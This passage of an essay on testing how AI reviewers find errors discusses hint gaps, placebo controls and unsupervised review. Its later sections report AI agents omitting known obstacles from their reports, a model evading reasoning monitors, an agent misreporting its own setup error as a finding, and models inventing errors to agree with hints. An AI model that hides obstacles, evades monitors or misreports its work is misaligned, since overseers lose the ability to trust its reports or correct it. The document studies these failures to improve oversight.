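Hints make a large difference when they remove most of the search, as when Semgrep replaced a whole file with one function. They also make a large difference for models that check little unless the request describes the checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code both gained at least 25 percentage points from long reviewing instructions, and GPT-5 nano gained 34 when told that a bug existed.

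A hint makes little difference when a capable model is already doing what the hint asks for. This probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained so little in the bug-finding test. GPT-5.5's small gain on the astrophysics papers is harder to classify, because the shorter instructions helped it more. Both models still missed many errors. Claude missed about 30% of the bugs with or without the hint, and GPT-5.5 missed nearly 40% of the planted errors.

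Strong hints fail for several reasons. A checklist can't supply the contents of a cited paper that the model neither remembers nor opens. A correct solution doesn't help much if the model can't match it to the student's steps. Sometimes the model reads the right passage and still misses the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than four times as many errors in machine-learning papers when it had detailed instructions, but it missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given only the faulty function.

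## Evaluation designs that separate discovery from recognition

The simplest way to measure a hint gap is to have a model assess some flawed reports, repeat the request with a hint, and subtract the first score from the second. The second score may be higher because the hint helped the model find the errors, but it may also be higher because the model had a second attempt, because the request was longer, or because the hint made the model more willing to object to anything. A sound design needs a separate comparison for each of these possibilities.

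### Building the test

Each flawed report first needs a sound version that differs from it in one fact. For the report on the image-sorting program, the appendix table in the sound version would show that none of the 500 test cases were in the training data, and the rest of the text would stay the same. Without such pairs, the flawed reports might be longer than the sound ones or cover harder subjects, and a model could tell them apart without understanding the errors.

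It is difficult to change one fact in a question without introducing other problems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of near-identical questions that are easy for people. They audited 251 of these groups and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that had altered the task.

The baseline should be a request a real user would send, such as "Assess this report." A baseline that asks whether the report contains errors, like the one in the bug-finding test, would probably make the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary use.

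Each hint on the ladder needs a fresh conversation, so that the model's earlier verdict can't influence the next one. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how models come to accept false claims, deals with a related problem by presenting the same cues either one after another or all at once, with equal opportunities to respond. Fixed acknowledgements and filler text keep the conversations comparable but make them less like natural dialogue.

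A fresh conversation doesn't remove the effect of a longer or more emphatic request. That takes a placebo hint, which has the same length and form as the real one but points nowhere. For the image-sorting report, the two might be:

- **True hint:** "This report contains a serious error in how the team separated test data from training data."
- **Placebo hint:** "This report contains a serious error somewhere in the work that the team describes in it."

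Both sentences have 16 words and state that an error exists. Only the first specifies what kind of error the model should look for, so any difference in results should come from that information. Another condition with neutral filler, like the one in the car-wash experiments, would show whether the extra length alone matters.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) shows how a placebo can overturn a result. The researchers placed French–English vocabulary notes before English test questions given to a small language model trained only on French. Scores on three tasks seemed to rise by 5 to 9 percentage points, which suggested that the model was using the translations. When the researchers kept the answer format constant, the relevant notes raised scores by 2.33 points and random, unrelated notes raised them by 2.60, so the translations themselves had no measurable benefit.

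The choice of placebo affects what the comparison measures. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which tests whether information about errors helps small coding models repair programs, uses two kinds. One keeps the structure of the error information but removes its content, and the other supplies a realistic error from a different task. In a test of reviewers, a hint borrowed from another task could send the model to the wrong passage and make it miss an error it would otherwise have found, which would make the true hint seem more helpful than it was. A borrowed hint is better suited to testing whether a model agrees with whatever it is told.

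Evaluators must also test every request on the sound reports, because a hint can raise false alarms as well as hits. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe, varying the text around the code but not the code itself. Reassuring text, for example, attributed the code to a principal security engineer, while alarming text attributed it to a junior developer. These changes moved hits and false alarms by nearly equal amounts. Models often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw.

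Finally, the evaluator has to score detection separately from repair, because a model may notice an error but miscalculate the correction, or silently replace an impossible value and get the right answer.

### Forty pairs of reports

In a hypothetical test of 40 pairs, a model finds the error in 12 of the flawed reports with the ordinary request, 18 with the placebo hint and 30 with the true hint. The hint gap is 75% minus 30%, or 45 percentage points. Added scrutiny, which the placebo also produces, accounts for 15 of those points, and the hint's content accounts for the other 30. Without the placebo, an evaluator would have credited all 45 to the content.

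The same hits can mean very different things depending on how the model responds to the sound reports. The table shows two possibilities. A false alarm means that the model reports the fault in the sound version, which doesn't have it.

| Request | Errors found in 40 flawed reports | False alarms in 40 sound reports, case A | False alarms in 40 sound reports, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 4 | 4 |
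| Placebo hint | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| True hint | 30 | 4 | 22 |

In case A, the hints help the model find more errors without increasing how often it flags sound reports. Its d′, which measures how well it tells flawed from sound work, rises from about 0.8 to 1.2 with the placebo and 2.0 with the true hint, so the information about the type of error has improved its judgement.

In case B, each increase in hits comes with an equal increase in false alarms. The model reports the fault in eight more flawed reports than sound ones under every request, and its d′ falls from about 0.8 to 0.5 with either hint. The 30 points credited to the hint's content mostly reflect agreement with the hint, because when told to expect overlapping data, the model claims to find it in 22 reports that have none.

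Scoring each pair as a unit shows the difference clearly. With the true hint in case A, the model must have judged both versions correctly in at least 26 of the 40 pairs. In case B, it could have done so in at most 18, because it cleared only 18 of the sound reports.

With only 40 pairs, the 15-point gain from added scrutiny is also uncertain. Suppose that with the placebo, the model found eight errors it had missed with the ordinary request, but missed two it had found. If the placebo made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. If the model then found 14 errors with the true hint that it had missed with the placebo, and missed two it had found, the corresponding figure would be 0.4%. The evaluator could be fairly confident that the hint's content mattered, but not that the added scrutiny did.

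The subtraction also assumes that both hints add the same amount of scrutiny. A specific accusation may seem more credible than a vague one and make the model search harder, in which case some of the 30 points would come from extra effort. If the 30 errors found with the true hint include the 12 found unprompted, the model discovered on its own only 40% of the errors it could recognise with help. It may have missed the other ten even with the hint because it lacked the knowledge or needed a stronger hint.

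### A chemistry protocol

Lavinda (2026, *Known Good, Known Bad*) tried several of these steps on a student organic chemistry experiment. The sound version described making 2.20 g of adipic acid by reacting 2.23 g of cyclohexene with hydrogen peroxide. The theoretical maximum was 3.97 g, so the yield was about 55.5%.

Each of the five flawed versions contained one intended error. One raised the product's mass to 4.80 g, more than the reaction could make. Another gave a melting point about 18 °C too low for pure adipic acid, and a third assigned a chemical bond to the wrong part of an infrared spectrum. A fourth cut the peroxide to far less than the reaction needed, and the fifth changed the volume of cyclohexene from 2.75 millilitres to 2.75 litres.

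Lavinda gave each version to the free ChatGPT website in a new conversation. The first message asked for the yield and a brief evaluation. The second asked "Are you sure?" and said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong with the results. The third asked the model to go through the data line by line and point out anything impossible or inconsistent.

The model found three of the five errors after the first message and all five after the second. The explicit audit in the third message had no errors left to find, and its wording can't explain an improvement that came before it. By the logic of the hint ladder, the second message was also at least as strong a hint as the audit, since it told the model that an error existed.

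Even the improvement at the second message has several possible causes, because the model received a claim from someone with authority, a request to reconsider and another attempt all at once. Lavinda acknowledges this and recommends testing the audit in a fresh conversation. A second message that only asked the model to restate its answer would help measure the effect of another attempt.

The unit error shows why repair should be scored separately from detection. The model first accepted 2.75 litres as correct, treated peroxide as the limiting reagent, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. After the second message, it recognised that the volume should probably have been in millilitres, but it claimed that peroxide would limit the reaction either way and kept the yield at 51.2%. With the corrected volume, cyclohexene is the limiting reagent and the yield is about 55.5%.

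The model expressed some unjustified doubt about the sound version. All six replies to the second message began by granting that the teaching assistant might be right, including the reply about the sound data. In that reply, the model kept its correct calculation but asked for more evidence, some of it reasonable. After the audit request, it called the melting point "almost too good" for the yield, although a pure product can come with a modest yield. Lavinda did not count any of this as a substantive false accusation, and one sound case is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

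Each version ran only once, on a model that the website did not identify, and Lavinda scored the answers knowing which version was which. Some of the pairs differed in more than the intended fact. The version with the wrong melting point also included a statement that the product was pure, and the version with too little peroxide listed an amount that did not quite match its description. Lavinda presents the results as a demonstration of the method. They are good evidence that detection and repair don't always occur together, but they can't establish how often a second question leads a model to find an error it missed.

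### Hidden dangers in household requests

*Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a pilot study published in a journal for high-school researchers, uses more models and tests whether they notice the one physical hazard concealed in each of twelve everyday requests. In one, someone plans to move a tall, full freezer alone by tipping it onto a corner, and asks how long to let it stand before switching it on. A helpful answer should warn that the freezer could topple onto them.

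The request is a good ordinary baseline because it mentions neither safety nor physics. The study gave each request four times to eight models from spring 2026, and a panel of four models judged whether each answer identified the hazard. If an answer missed it, the study asked the model once, in the same conversation, whether anything about the situation could go wrong or be unsafe.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.41 and 1.00 unprompted and between 0.94 and 1.00 after the follow-up. Grok 4.3 improved most, from 0.41 to 0.94, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 0.67 to 0.98. Claude Opus 4.7 found every hazard without help. The gains suggest that the weaker models knew enough to recognise most of the hazards but often did not mention them until asked about safety.

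The follow-up tells the model to think about safety without naming a hazard. Only models that had missed something received it, so it could correct failures but could almost never make a correct answer wrong. Some of the gain could have come from a second attempt alone. A useful placebo would have been an equally long follow-up asking whether the model had anything to add about cost or convenience.

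The study included two controls with no real hazard, each describing an apparent danger that is actually a misconception. The models seldom invented a hazard in them, with an average score of 0.06. But the study never asked the follow-up question about the controls, so the false-alarm rate after that hint is unknown. A model that invents a danger whenever someone asks about safety could have improved just as much on the twelve main requests if it guessed the right danger.

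The pilot also scored explanations separately. One request involved a wallpaper steamer that puffed steam over the user's arm. Steam burns badly because it releases a lot of heat as it condenses on the skin. After the follow-up, all four judges agreed that the model had identified the danger in 97% of cases, up from 69%, but they accepted its explanation of the cause in only 12%, up from 9%. The hint was enough for the model to recognize the danger but not to explain it fully, though the scoring may have been too strict about naming the exact mechanism.

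The study used only twelve hazards, all written and checked by one person, so its scores depend heavily on the choice of requests. No people answered the same requests for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The results support the view that asking one question can recover many unreported dangers, but the exact gaps measured may not apply to other hazards, let alone to reviews of papers.

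### When a better score conceals the same misses

Some evaluations compare the number of errors a model reports with the number present. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, built a test called ErrorBench to show how this comparison can go wrong. It contains 123 short passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven errors. Six models received the passages with no error count, with the true count, and with counts that were usually too high or too low by two.

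One of the scores, Count-F1, rewards a model for reporting the right number of errors, even if the errors it reports aren't real. If a passage has four errors and the model lists four correct phrases as mistakes, it gets a perfect score. Telling the model that there are four errors therefore gives it most of what it needs to score well.

Telling GPT-5.4 the true number of errors raised its Count-F1 from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for overlap with the actual errors stayed near 0.20. In a further test on 83 passages, the models also had to write a corrected text, which allowed a stricter check of their changes. Telling them the true number raised Count-F1 by an average of 0.22 but the correction score by only 0.04. The scores use different scales, but the comparison still shows that most of the apparent improvement did not come from finding the right errors.

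False counts had a similar effect. When the stated number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors on average. The number reported by the two Gemini models hardly changed, but they reported too few errors under every request, so this is weak evidence that they resist misleading hints. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when it was given no count. When told there were six, it reported the same one and invented five others.

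Even a score based on the location of errors can mislead. In the main test, all six models scored higher on overlap with the actual errors when the stated count was too low than when it was correct. This is probably because the score penalises wrong reports more heavily than missed errors, so a model that reports fewer errors can score higher without finding any new ones. Yang recommends withholding the count and reporting location-based scores. Reporting hits and false alarms separately would also help readers see where a change in the combined score came from.

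ErrorBench has no error-free passages, so it can't measure how often a model would invent mistakes in sound text. It also ran each request only once, so a good score can hide failures, since a model may find an error in one run and miss it in the next.

Humanity's First Exam measures that kind of unreliability. Its final version has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each model answered every question six times. If it got c of its n answers right, the chances for k of those answers drawn at random are:

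at least one right = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

all right = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If a model gets five of six answers right, a random draw of four has a 100% chance of including at least one right answer, which describes the model's best performance. The chance that all four are right is 33%, which describes its consistency.

The five best models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also considered 16 answers for each group of four questions, four per question. The chance of at least one success was 100% for all five models, but the chance that all 16 answers were right averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. A benchmark that reported only the chance of at least one success would hide many failures.

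The difference partly reflects how demanding the second standard is. A model that was right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 72% of the time. Most of the gap for the best models comes from combining four different questions. On a single question, they succeeded at least once in four tries 97% to 98% of the time, and in all four tries 94% to 98% of the time. The questions don't involve reviewing anyone's work, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had answered wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to easy tasks in general.

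The size of a hint gap can depend greatly on whether the evaluation measures best performance or consistency. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of error in 20% of single runs without a hint and 80% with one, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the evaluator allows ten independent runs and counts an error as found when any of them reports it, the rates become 89% and nearly 100%, and the gap shrinks to 11 points. An editor who requests one review without giving a hint has only a 20% chance of learning about the error, so an evaluation should report that rate first.

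### Whether a suspected test is still unprompted

A model may suspect it is being tested even when the request does not mention a test. An appendix that neatly contradicts the headline result may look planted, or the report may resemble a familiar benchmark. The model could then search harder than it would for a real editor. The discovery would still be unprompted by the definition used here, because the request did not suggest an error. But the score might overstate how many errors the model would find in ordinary use.

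Models can often recognise tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, and leave open whether models act on what they notice.

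Asking a model whether an interaction is a test has the same weakness as a hinted test of error finding, because both measure cued recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model's answer doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test unprompted while answering the original request.

Researchers can also get evidence from a model's internal activity, without asking it a question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models studied. But information can be present in a model without affecting its answer, as in the experiments on hidden constraints. The classifiers may also respond to the style of benchmark questions, which often differs from that of real requests.

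The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being evaluated is mixed. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, told eight models that they were being evaluated and found no overall effect on their accuracy or refusals. On safety-related requests, however, one model refused more often and another less often. This is a single-author draft, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a separate study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

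A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter more when the test concerns its conduct. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. Finding an error in a paper mainly tests ability, so there is some reason to expect suspicion to have less effect there.

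Reviewing also involves judgement, and a model's beliefs about the consequences may influence its verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) adds one sentence about consequences to an AI judge's instructions and keeps the material the same. The judge became more lenient when told that high scores would lead to a system's release to millions of users, although the researchers had expected it to become stricter. An AI reviewer might likewise change its threshold if it thought its verdict had no real effect.

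An evaluator could test this by telling the model that the exercise is an evaluation, without mentioning errors, and comparing the hits and false alarms with those from the ordinary request. A large difference would show that suspicion matters. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might already have suspected a test. The same doubt applies to Jonnalagadda's null result, since many of the prompts came from existing benchmarks.

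Making the test less recognisable is therefore more useful. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated awareness. Its experiments concerned misbehaviour by AI agents, but for a test of reviewers they suggest using errors that a competent researcher could plausibly make and mixing a few flawed reports among many sound ones. An evaluator who wants to ask whether the material looked like a test should do so in a separate conversation after the review, since asking beforehand would be a hint.

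## AI review with no one to supply the hint

A hint that helps a model find an error usually comes from someone who already knew about the error. Semgrep could give its models the one faulty function because the flaw was already public. A person who can give such a hint has done about half of the reviewer's work and needs the model mainly to confirm a suspicion.

In unsupervised review, an AI's verdict takes effect without a person checking the reviewed material, so nobody can suspect a flaw and hint at it. A journal could put a hint into every request, but it would have to choose the hint without knowing which reports are flawed or how, and the hint might also change the AI's verdicts on sound reports.

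### One thousand reports

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 reports, 100 of which contain a serious flaw. It publishes every report that its AI reviewer passes. The reviewer finds 30% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound reports. The table compares this reviewer with one that finds 90% of the flaws and raises just as many false alarms.

| | Finds 30% of flaws | Finds 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
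| Flawed reports flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Sound reports flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Flawed reports passed | 70 | 10 |
| Sound reports passed | 810 | 810 |
| Share of passed reports that are flawed | 8.0% | 1.2% |

Before the review, 10% of the reports were flawed. The weaker reviewer lowers that only to 8.0%, so its approval adds little information.

The two columns could describe the same model, tested first with an ordinary request and then with a hint that names the type of flaw. A journal that had seen only the score with the hint would expect to publish 10 flawed reports but would publish 70.

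The calculation works for any starting point if the shares are written as odds:

odds of a flaw after passing = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here the odds that a report is flawed start at 1 to 9. The reviewer's approval multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, which lowers them to about 1 to 11.6. With 90% detection, approval lowers them to 1 to 81. If a reviewer flags flawed and sound reports equally often, the multiplier is 1 and its approval doesn't change the odds.

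Giving the hint with every report would help only if the false-alarm rate stayed low. Suppose it rose to 50%, as it did for the judge that Park and colleagues told to look for missing premises. If the reviewer caught 90% of flawed reports, it would pass 10 flawed reports and 450 sound ones, so 2.2% of the published reports would be flawed. But it would flag 540 reports, 450 of them sound. The journal would have to pay people to examine more than half of its submissions, or reject half of the sound ones.

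Many organisations would have a person check only what the AI flags. In the original example, that person would examine 120 reports and clear the 90 sound ones. The journal would then publish 970 reports, of which 70 (7.2%) would be flawed. This check can remove every false alarm, but it can't catch the flawed reports that the AI passed, because nobody looks at them.

### What a second reviewer adds

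One remedy is to add a second AI reviewer and publish only the reports that both pass. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, it finds 30% of the 70 remaining flaws, or 21, and leaves 49. If it misses the same flaws as the first, all 70 remain.

| Second reviewer | Flawed reports passed | Sound reports passed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 810 | 8.0% |
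| Independent misses and false alarms | 49 | 729 | 6.3% |
| Same misses and same false alarms | 70 | 810 | 8.0% |
| Same misses but independent false alarms | 70 | 729 | 8.8% |

In the last case, adding a reviewer makes the published reports slightly worse on average, because the reviewer rejects 81 additional sound reports and no additional flawed ones.

Even completely independent reviewers are an inefficient substitute for one good reviewer. It would take seven of them, each finding 30% of the flaws, to leave fewer than 10 flawed reports undetected. Because each would add its own false alarms, together they would also flag about 470 of the 900 sound reports.

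There is good evidence that a model repeats many of its mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied what they call self-consistent errors in answers to science and trivia questions. They took a model's most likely answer and generated 15 more with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a greater share of the larger models' mistakes.

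A common check is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree, but this fails on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats each time. Tan and colleagues measured how often such a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples, but 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors. The low figure follows partly from the definition, since a method that relies on disagreement can't detect an error when every answer agrees. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 53% to 75%, but still worse than on errors that varied.

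A different model may not repeat the same errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model would not necessarily have caught the other 90%, because it may have made the same error only some of the time or given another wrong answer. It is also much larger and probably knew more.

The researchers then trained a classifier to spot wrong answers from the activations of the model that gave them, and added the activations of a second model reading the same answer. On one set of science questions, the classifier scored 82.5% with Qwen2.5-7B's activations alone and 87.9% when Llama3.1-70B's were added. It scored 87.4% with Llama's activations alone, so most of the gain came from those activations rather than from combining the two models. Adding a second model with only three billion parameters raised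 the score by just one or two points.

This test covered short factual answers from older models and required access to the models' internal activity, which users of most commercial systems don't have. But Litvak's test of reviewers supports the same conclusion. Different models together found far more errors than the best one alone, while repeating one model added nothing. If a model found 71% of the errors in each run and its misses were independent, three runs would find about 98%. For a journal, running one model three times could thus find no more errors than running it once, while adding a second company's model might find considerably more.

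### Models judging their own work

A reviewer is least independent of the author when both are the same model, and the models Tsui tested seldom caught their own mistakes. Starting a new conversation removes the record of the model's earlier reasoning, but it does not remove any misunderstanding that led to the mistake.

A model may also overrate its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI regularly does, and graded the results by hand against the group's standard for its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's benchmark index are roughly equal. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to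 better work by people.

Relying on a first attempt resembles premature closure, but it could also come from a model's habit of finishing a task as soon as it has something to submit. A model might prefer its own work because it recognises the style, or because it judges all work by the same poor standards. To test this, an evaluator could have two models judge both of their outputs. If each rates its own output higher than the other model does, poor standards alone can't explain the preference, unless each model's standards favour the kind of work it produces.

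Neither explanation would reassure a company that has a model review its own programs. A model that overrates its own work has little reason to revise it, and the same bias could lead it to approve the work unrevised.

An earlier round of Epoch's tests, which gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), produced an error that the right question would probably have exposed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could generate, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

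Suppose a model is tested in 100 runs, of which 60 give a right answer and 22 give no answer. The model appears to be right 60% of the time, but it was right in 77% of the 78 runs that finished. A write-up that reports 60% could still be internally consistent and have correct arithmetic. To find the error, a reviewer has to ask why the 22 runs failed, check the limit, and repeat them with a higher one. Epoch's staff noticed the problem, but they were examining the work closely to grade it.

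An AI's account of its own research is harder to check without an outside result to compare it with. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published and that the models had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains.

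### Obstacles that agents leave out

A reviewer can't find an error by reading a report that omits all evidence of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests, the two models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

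OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes its summary that both models were more likely to omit "known obstacles". An agent that omits a known obstacle has already noticed the problem, so it has failed to report rather than failed to search.

Suppose an agent must analyse five data files, finds one missing, and writes up the other four without mentioning the missing file. If the write-up gives no file count, nothing in it is inconsistent. A second AI that reviews only the write-up would have to suspect that a file was missing without any sign of it. If it also receives the agent's action log, it can find the failed attempt to open the file.

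Reading the agent's written reasoning might also expose the omission, but this check may be getting weaker. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor did in some tests. Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores on the other alignment tests are less reassuring than they look, because more capable models face harder work and may be better at recognising a test.

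OpenAI's remedy is in effect an automated hint. Instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce omissions of obstacles. This suggests that the models can mention obstacles when prompted, and that nobody needs to know about the particular missing file. But someone had to discover that agents omit obstacles before anyone could write the instructions.

### Where people are checking less

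Utah is loosening its supervision of a prescribing AI in unusually explicit stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the state has let Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since October. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

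The early stages can rule out frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using a 95% confidence limit. After 500 cases without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring in the first 500 cases.

These figures also assume that the physician recognises every mistake. A physician who reviews a prescription using only the information the AI collected may not notice a question the AI never asked. Finding a mistake before approving the prescription can protect the patient, but finding it in a later review can only correct the treatment. Reviewing a weekly sample can reveal that mistakes have become more common, but it would miss most individual mistakes. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications,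 though those patients at least have an existing prescription.

In peer review and code review, AI has so far often been used in addition to human review. The AI reviews at AAAI-26, for example, carried a label so readers could treat them with caution. But an extra review only helps if people still read the papers and code as carefully as before. If a programmer only skims the changes because the AI found nothing, the review has become partly unsupervised without anyone deciding that it should.

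Some experiments now use a benchmark instead of a person to judge an AI's work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of another model. Each agent worked on one problem, such as deception or flattery. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and tried to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

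Across ten such problems, the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. The agents apparently needed no hints from experts on this kind of task, which is evidence that unsupervised AI work isn't always poor.

But the task was favourable because the benchmarks could measure success. The paper contrasts it with work that is hard to supervise, and cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an AI researcher's errors in such work can go undetected because human judgement is flawed. Benchmarks can also miss failures, because an agent may find a way to raise its score without removing the problem. To guard against this, the researchers also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits of the model's behaviour, and on larger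 models, and the improvements carried over to all three. An AI reviewing a paper usually has no comparable independent tests.

### Automating the hint

Defenders of unsupervised review can reply that a hint doesn't have to come from a person who suspects a particular report. A program can run through a checklist, divide the material into small parts, assign reviewers to different types of error, and repeat the process. It can also prompt the model with 500 questions about a report, even if most of them are irrelevant. If one is the question a perceptive editor would have asked, the model gets the hint it needs.

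Checklists have the most supporting evidence, although detailed instructions helped some models far more than others. They seem to work best when the model has to answer each item separately, as in the experiment by Fox and colleagues, because it can't just skim the list.

A longer list of checks flags more sound reports. Suppose each check wrongly flags 1% of sound reports, independently of the others. A list of 20 checks would then flag 18% of sound reports, and a list of 50 would flag 39%. A journal can reduce these false objections by requiring evidence for each objection, but that adds a step at which the model can dismiss a real error.

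A program can automate the hint that helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Semgrep's test by dividing the code and presenting every function in turn, so no one has to know beforehand which function is faulty. Fort's process did something similar with whole files. The difficulty is that most of the code is sound, so false alarms can accumulate. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per file would produce about 350 false alarms in the roughly 35,000 FreeBSD files that Fort scanned.

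Dividing a report into sections also hides errors that depend on two distant passages. In the image-sorting report, neither the appendix table nor the 94% looks wrong on its own. A program could show the model every pair of sections, but a report with 20 sections has 190 pairs. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of sound pairs, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 85% of sound reports of that length.

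**Reviewers assigned to different types of error** would each have a separate allowance of comments. This could stop a checklist from displacing other faults, which happened in the study by Lee and colleagues, but their study didn't test such a team. False alarms could be common. If three specialists each objected to half of the sound reports, as the omission-targeted judge did, and their mistakes were independent, seven-eighths of those reports would draw at least one objection. Whoever or whatever merges the specialists' findings may also leave out some that matter.

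Sending each finding to a second model that tries to refute it can reduce false alarms, as it seemed to in Fort's tests, but it may also increase the number of missed errors. If the second model shares the first model's misunderstandings, it may reject correct findings for the same reason that the first model would have missed them.

Repeated passes help only with errors that a model finds some of the time. Suppose a model finds 30 of 100 flaws in a single run. If each flaw has a 30% chance of detection in every run, five runs would leave only about 17 undiscovered, but if the model finds the same 30 every time, they would leave 70. Both cases produce the same score on a single run, and a second run would start to distinguish them. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found suggest that models often fall between the two. Every repetition can also add false alarms. A journal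 could limit these by counting only the errors found in several runs, but it would then discard some of the rarely detected errors that make repetition worthwhile.

### Errors that nobody listed

All four methods work best on kinds of error that someone has already thought of. Suppose a checklist covers 80 of the 100 flaws in the thousand reports, and the reviewer finds 90% of the listed flaws and 30% of the rest. It misses 8 listed flaws and 14 unlisted ones, so 22 flawed reports get through instead of 70. That improvement is large enough to justify using a checklist if false alarms stay near 10%.

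However, nearly two-thirds of the remaining flaws are now of a kind not on the list. The reviewer would score 90% on a test that plants only listed errors, although its real detection rate is 78%. The journal would then have the least reliable information about the errors its process is most likely to miss.

A model can write a new checklist for each report, as in the experiment by Fox and colleagues, but there the list came from a transcript that contained everything the medical note should have included. Most papers have no such reference. If a model has to decide for itself what a sound experiment would have reported, it may leave off the list the same things it would have overlooked in an ordinary review. A different model could write the list, and people could add to it each time an error was found after publication. The process would then catch more errors of known kinds, but it would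 let through the first examples of each new kind.

GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment shows how this would work. Now that Epoch's staff have noticed the mistake, it is easy to add "Check whether a low token limit cut off any of the runs" to a checklist. Before then, a general instruction to look for alternative explanations might have caught the mistake, but it would also have produced many objections that didn't apply.

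### Unaided human reviewers

People also miss most planted errors when nobody gives them a hint, so comparing AI reviewers with a perfect one would be unfair. The journal reviewers who read clinical trials with nine planted errors found 29% of the errors on average. That is close to the 30% in the thousand-report example, so replacing one of those journal reviewers with the weaker AI reviewer would change the result very little.

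Some models now have much higher rates, such as GPT-5.5's 71% in Litvak's test. That figure can't be compared directly with the 29%, because the papers, errors and scoring differed. Someone reviewing a clinical trial for a journal may also spend time judging whether the question was worth asking, which would not raise their score on such a test.

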